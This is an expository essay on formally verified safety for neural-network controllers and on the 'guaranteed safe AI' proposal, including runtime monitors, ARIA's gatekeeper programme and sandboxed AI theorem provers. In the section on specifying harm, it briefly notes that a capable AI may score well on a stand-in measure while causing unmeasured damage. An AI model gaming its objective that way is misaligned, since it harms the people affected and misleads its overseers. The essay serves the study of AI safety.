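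Two other projects applied the idea to learned controllers. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues modelled a vehicle that must arrive with a particular heading and speed. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Lin, Mitsch and colleagues combined theorem proving with calculations of reachable states in a monitor that checks short-term and long-term safety together.

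### Verifying a network before it runs

A monitor has to check every decision for as long as the system operates, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method, VerSAILLE, for showing in advance that a trained network would never trigger the monitor. It has three steps:

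1. Prove a control envelope safe in dL, using an invariant J.
2. Derive the controller monitor CM from the envelope with ModelPlex.
3. Have a neural-network verifier search for a state x in which J holds but the network's decision g(x) breaks the rule:

```
J(x)  and  not CM(x, g(x))
```

If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the network can replace the envelope in the safety theorem. Whenever J holds, the envelope permits the network's decision, so the induction in the envelope's proof also applies to the network. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program, which they call its mirror, so that a dL formula can refer to it.

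The guarantee has no time limit because VerSAILLE checks a single decision from every state in J instead of following trajectories, and induction extends the result to all later decisions. A simulation follows the system forwards and has to stop at some point. Tools that calculate all reachable states at once also work up to a fixed time, and their approximations can make the result inconclusive.

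Teuber and colleagues compared their tool, N³V, with four existing tools on a neural network for cruise control. The best of the four took 711 seconds to show that the car would drive safely for a tenth of a second, and only when starting from 0.009% of the states. The other three reached no conclusion. N³V took 124 seconds to analyse a retrained version of the network over the whole state space, and showed that it was safe for unlimited time except at very small gaps between cars.

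Cruise control also shows what the verifier looks for. In the example, the car can brake at 100 units and makes a decision every 0.1 units of time. Suppose the gap is 5 and the car is approaching at 25. Braking at once uses up 3.1 of the gap, so J holds. If the network keeps the speed constant until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes unavoidable. One of the trained networks made a decision near this state that led to a crash.

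Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers can only handle linear conditions. N³V therefore divides the problem into pieces, approximates the curves with straight lines and passes the pieces to an existing verifier. It then rechecks each apparent violation against the exact formula. For the largest aircraft problem, the method produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

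The aircraft networks came from other researchers, Julian and colleagues, who had trained them to issue ACAS X advisories. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them against the safe regions from the earlier ACAS X study:

| Network | Hidden layers | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 layers of 64 units | 87–300 seconds | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs |
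| Cruise control, retrained | 4 layers of 64 units | 70–277 seconds | Safe except at very small gaps |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | 6 layers of 45 units | 21 and 17 minutes | Safe if the intruder flies level |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | 6 layers of 45 units | 3.7–5.5 hours | Unsafe |

The researchers repaired the cruise-control network by starting more of its training runs in the regions where N³V had found errors. After two rounds, unsafe decisions remained only at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

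One of the unsafe aircraft networks advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The six networks each had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions with unsafe advice. The theorem behind the check assumes that the pilot responds immediately, and it requires every advisory to be safe even if no later advisory corrects it. Some of these regions therefore probably contain advice that could have been corrected later, as happened with the original table. The two positive results leave out the "clear of conflict" message, and when the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found unsafe advice from these two networks too.

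The strongest argument for verification comes from a simulated airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then found in 4.1 hours that the airship's decisions were potentially unsafe across large parts of the input space. The gusts in training were random, so the sequences that would have caused a crash had hardly ever occurred.

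The largest networks verified this way have 270 hidden units. About 10,000 weights connect their hidden layers, whereas large language models have billions of weights. Faster computers alone won't make it possible to verify networks that large, because in the worst case each additional unit doubles the work. The method also requires a dL model in which the network's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

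### A neural highway driver

Prebet and colleagues tried monitoring, Justified Speculative Control (JSC) and advance verification on the same problem, controlling a car on a simulated highway. A conference had set the problem as a challenge and supplied a written specification, a simulator and trained networks.

They first proved in KeYmaera X that a car following their control envelope never collides with a car ahead or behind in a single lane. The other car can brake or accelerate at any moment, within known limits. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, and the starting position must leave enough room for the fallback action to prevent a crash. The proof also allows for brakes that don't always deliver full force. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the rear car is guaranteed only 3 m/s². The front car needs 90 metres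 to stop and the rear car needs 150, so the distance between them has to exceed 60 metres plus the length of a car.

The neural network part applies only to driving behind another car. The network's input can also include up to three more cars further along the lane. The verification assumes that each of these is faster than the car behind it, so it doesn't cover a traffic jam building up ahead.

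The supplied networks did not match the specification, in which braking slows the car down. In the simulator's default configuration, the brake command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when given that command. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own network, with commands that control acceleration directly.

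The verifier, by now called NCubeV, took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions where this network's decisions were unsafe. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all preventable by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

The researchers also ran 1,000 tests in which the car started from a safe position and the car in front made an emergency stop. On its own, the network crashed in 99.6% of them. With either a monitor or JSC, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The monitor replaces a rejected action with braking, while JSC takes the network's most likely permitted action. As a result, the car with JSC held a steady speed in 6.3% of the time steps, which the monitored car never did.

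Prebet and colleagues say that these safeguards "provably" avoid the crashes, but the proof doesn't fully cover this experiment. The simulator departed from the dL model so often that the usual model monitor would have switched JSC off in most situations, so they replaced that monitor with a looser check that the current state satisfies the invariant. They also wrote their monitor in Python, without VeriPhy's verified compilation. The absence of crashes in the simulator is therefore partly an experimental result.

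They then trained a second network, with only two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. This time, other cars often braked hard during training, and the network completed 1,000 emergency-stop tests without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, so the second network failed verification, as the first had. Simulations started in these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when other cars braked hard.

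In 221 of the new simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculates motion in short steps, and they disappeared when the steps were made smaller. Almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. The written specification helped to settle whether the model or the simulator was wrong, but Prebet and colleagues point out that there won't always be one.

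## The documentary record: Platzer's work and guaranteed safe AI

Platzer's most direct link to the AI safety movement is a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The grant, part of the institute's 2015 programme, was for his project "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". In the technical abstract, which appears in Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016), Platzer writes that the safety analysis of ACAS X took "non-negligible effort". He thought this worthwhile for a system used around the world, but he wanted proofs to take less effort so that more AI-based machines could have them.

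In the first year, Platzer's group worked mainly on its theorem prover, releasing KeYmaera X as open-source software and automating more of the reasoning. Fulton and Platzer also developed a logic that represents proofs as objects a separate program can check. They hoped these proofs would serve as lasting explanations of why people consider an AI-controlled machine safe. Work on learning came later, in the 2018 paper on Justified Speculative Control, which acknowledges the grant.

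The institute interviewed Platzer that year in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018). The interviewer introduces AI as a technology that could pose "existential challenges", but Platzer himself talks about cars and other machines. He says that the simplicity that makes a system predictable is "somewhat at odds with the flexibility" that AI needs. He wants a car to consider several models of what is happening and switch between them, because a driver ahead might be looking for a parking space or about to change lanes.

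In a later interview, Kamburjan's *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (2023), Platzer discusses programs written by language models. He argues that a program needs a justification no matter who wrote it, so he disagrees with the many people who say that such programs make verification more important. But he says human programmers have at least convinced themselves informally that their code works, whereas nobody can tell what a language model intended beyond the text it produced.

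Platzer doesn't say in either interview whether he thinks AI might escape human control or threaten human survival, and his 2024 essay on AI doesn't address the question. Accepting money from an organisation that worries about these outcomes doesn't show that he shares the worry.

### Intersymbolic AI

That essay, Platzer's *Intersymbolic AI* (2024), calls for a new field that combines two kinds of AI. In symbolic AI, such as logic or chess search, each part has its own meaning. In subsymbolic AI, such as a neural network, the whole does something useful although no single weight means anything. If every rainy picture in a network's training data shows a night scene, the network may learn to recognise night instead of rain. Logic can't interpret a picture, but it can prove that there is no rain, given that rain makes the road wet and the road is dry.

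Platzer wants each kind of AI to do what it is good at. Engineers might use logic to understand a machine, let a neural network learn to control it, and then use logic again to make sure the network's decisions are safe. His examples include Justified Speculative Control, VerSAILLE, and neural networks that help theorem provers find proofs. He warns that a badly designed combination can spoil the learning. For example, a car trained with a safeguard that brakes for it might learn to accelerate at full speed all the time.

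Platzer cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, for the general problem of knowing whether a learned system's answer is right. Many AI safety researchers also cite this paper, so he knows at least some of the AI safety literature.

Other researchers soon took up his term. *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI* (ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer, 2025) introduces a two-day conference track on the subject and credits Platzer with calling for its study in his 2024 keynote. This is clear evidence of his influence, but only among specialists in formal methods, and Schaefer works at the same institute as Platzer.

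### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

The term "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests can't establish the safety of a very capable AI system, because testers may miss a serious failure and the system may behave differently once in use. They want the system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

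Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scales can be applied to Platzer's car and obstacle:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Platzer's car | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The differential equations, with the limits on braking and reaction time | 3 or 4 out of 5 |
| Safety specification | The condition p < o | 3 out of 7 |
| Verifier | A proof in KeYmaera X | 9 out of 10 |
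| Runtime check that the world model still holds | The model monitor | Not graded |

The world model is hard to grade. The paper places models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but its description of level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from fundamental physics, and nobody has given such a proof for the car. The specification gets a low grade because it covers only one kind of harm. A car that satisfies p < o could still injure its passengers by braking too hard.

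The mathematics also matches. In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. A hybrid program is a special case that returns a set of possible next states without probabilities. The paper recommends modelling people the same way. The model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe in every case. Prebet and colleagues treated the other drivers on their simulated highway this way.

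The paper also covers both ways Platzer's group handles neural networks. The verifier can approve each output before it takes effect, as a controller monitor does, or check the whole system in advance, as VerSAILLE does. If observations contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup system should take over, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

However, guaranteed safe AI is much broader than dL. Under its definition, the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety. The paper's examples include a household robot, a medical adviser and an AI that designs interventions in the climate.

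### Citations and common ancestors

The July 2024 version of the position paper cites nothing by Platzer, Fulton, Mitsch, Bohrer, Yong Kiam Tan, Jeannin or Ghorbal. Its discussion of hand-written models for aircraft and self-driving cars was an obvious place to do so, but Dalrymple and colleagues cite other groups' work there, including the verification of a small autonomous racing car with a neural controller.

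The omission is only weak evidence that they didn't know Platzer's work, because they also leave out the well-known shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. The seven works they list as central examples of guaranteed safe AI all share authors with the position paper, so the list mostly shows whose research programmes the paper brought together.

At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their ideas were, and they call this a key cause of the paper. Dalrymple also credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model", which separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Their account of the paper's origins doesn't involve Platzer.

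Max Tegmark is a possible link, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and may well have known about the project it funded. But in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) trace their approach to a 2018 talk by Tegmark and a paper and a talk by Omohundro. They credit George Necula's work from the 1990s for programs that carry their own safety proofs.

Their plan also differs from Platzer's. They want computer chips that run only programs proven to meet agreed safety rules. They expect most powerful programs that pass to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Platzer's group keeps the neural network and checks its decisions.

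Formal verification has long had this structure, which explains the similarity between dL and guaranteed safe AI more simply than influence does. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the typical procedure as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to verify. They don't cite Platzer either, and Seshia later became a core author of the position paper. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their three-part design isn't new and trace it to the General Problem Solver, a program published by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1961. Platzer names the same program as one of the beginnings of symbolic AI.

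Platzer's 2024 essay doesn't cite Dalrymple, but it appeared in the same year as the position paper, so the omission is also weak evidence of whether one group influenced the other. The documents are consistent with two groups building on the same earlier work largely separately, although they can't rule out influence through conversations or uncited papers.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits when they do jobs such as balancing an electricity grid.

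The programme has since changed course. In May 2026, its current director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own models to building mathematical tools for AI agents to use. She also wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme will run until the end of 2027.

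Much of the new plan would be familiar to Platzer's students. Ammann wants to model systems that mix discrete control with continuous motion and may contain neural networks, and to check at runtime whether observations fit the model. But she doesn't want to commit to one modelling language, because that would limit what the tools can cover. ARIA is looking for a common foundation for expressing and combining many such languages, and dL would presumably be one candidate.

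There is one indirect connection. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified components can work in practice. Platzer was one of the principal investigators on a HACMS project to generate reliable controllers for vehicles, according to the *Research Projects of André Platzer* page. HACMS funded many other teams, so Ammann's reference to it doesn't show that Platzer's part in it shaped ARIA's plans.

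### People have no equations of motion

A car's position and speed follow from a few equations, but nobody has equations like these for people or societies. Even traffic is hard to model. Seshia and colleagues write that in a city at rush hour, it may be impossible to list all the relevant variables, let alone every way they could change. A model that allows for anything raises so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

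They propose working out which assumptions the safety proof depends on and having the car monitor those while it drives. The car then doesn't need a complete model of the city, but it needs something safe to do when an assumption fails. A car can usually brake, but the equivalent is less obvious for an AI that has already given someone bad medical advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car makes two decisions a second, or 7,200 an hour, and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed probability that an hour's drive is safe is then only about 49%. Raising that to 99% would require an ε of roughly 1 in 700,000. Somebody also has to establish ε, and a proof can't do that because ε is a claim about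 the world.

Listing everything a person might do also has limits. It works on a highway because the driver ahead can only brake so hard, but a chatbot's user might do almost anything with its answer, including something terrible. If the model of the user allows for that, the verifier will reject nearly every useful answer. If it doesn't, the guarantee won't cover the cases people worry about most.

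Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This inference seems too quick, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, but this doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model of a society.

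Andrew Dickson pressed the objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a guarantee about the physical world needs precise data about its current state as well as the right laws, and that neither an adequate model nor adequate data is likely to exist soon for something like a human body. The position paper partly concedes the point, saying that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic because the answer depends on facts about human cells. It proposes to infer those facts from data while allowing cautiously for error.

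*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues are less worried, because current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. Platzer, whose own doubts are about everyday knowledge, calls formalising everything that common sense requires "nearly infeasible". A program with the rule that birds fly will be wrong about penguins, and one with an exception for penguins will be wrong about a penguin with a jet pack.

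AI may at least help to write the models. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), Kabra and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer, asked language models to translate 20 undergraduate physics problems into differential game logic, an extension of dL that also covers opponents. They checked whether each translation led to the problem's known solution. With five attempts at each problem, the success rate was 70%. Today's language models would probably do better, but an engineer modelling a new machine has no known solution to check against, so a wrong model might go unnoticed. All 20 problems also concerned motion, where scientists already know the equations.

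### Specifying harm

In the theorem about the car, the condition p < o is enough to define safety. Seshia and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians, since nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from every object. This avoids defining a pedestrian, but the proof still depends on an assumption about how often the recogniser is wrong.

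It doesn't help much with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, because the harm lies in what happens to people afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition, based on work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments, which would leave a patient's health at 0.4 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the first is harmful if the default is 0.6, but not if the default is 0.3, as it might be for a disease whose patients usually do badly. Whether an action counts as harmful therefore depends on the default, which someone has to choose and people will disagree about.

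A simpler measure could stand in for harm, but a capable AI may find ways to score well on it while doing damage the measure misses. The paper acknowledges this and replies that other approaches also have to tell an AI what to aim for. That is true, but an error in a specification may do more damage when there is a proof that the system meets the specification, because people will trust the result more.

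The proposals are most convincing where the specification is short. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is easy to state formally, although programmers keep failing to meet it. ARIA's programme is moving in this direction with its shift towards cybersecurity.

### Who writes the proofs?

The third objection is that proofs take too much expert labour, as the original ACAS X proof did. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this is true today but expect AI to take over most of the work. They suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it learns little about the outside world and has few ways to do harm.

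The plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI, because a small program can check any proof the AI finds. Platzer had made a similar argument in his 2018 interview. An error in any of the 66,000 lines of code in KeYmaera X's predecessor could have made a proof wrong, whereas KeYmaera X relies on a small core. Creighton quotes him as saying that automation can then be "much more courageous", since the core catches its mistakes.

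This objection is now much weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that AI systems could prove 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, but humans had already proved all of those theorems. In 2024, Platzer still thought it unrealistic to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, without human help. But by 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of new research results.

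Easier proofs do not answer the other two objections. As AI takes over the proving, Ammann expects the remaining risk to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. ARIA's programme therefore includes developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they rely on a proof.
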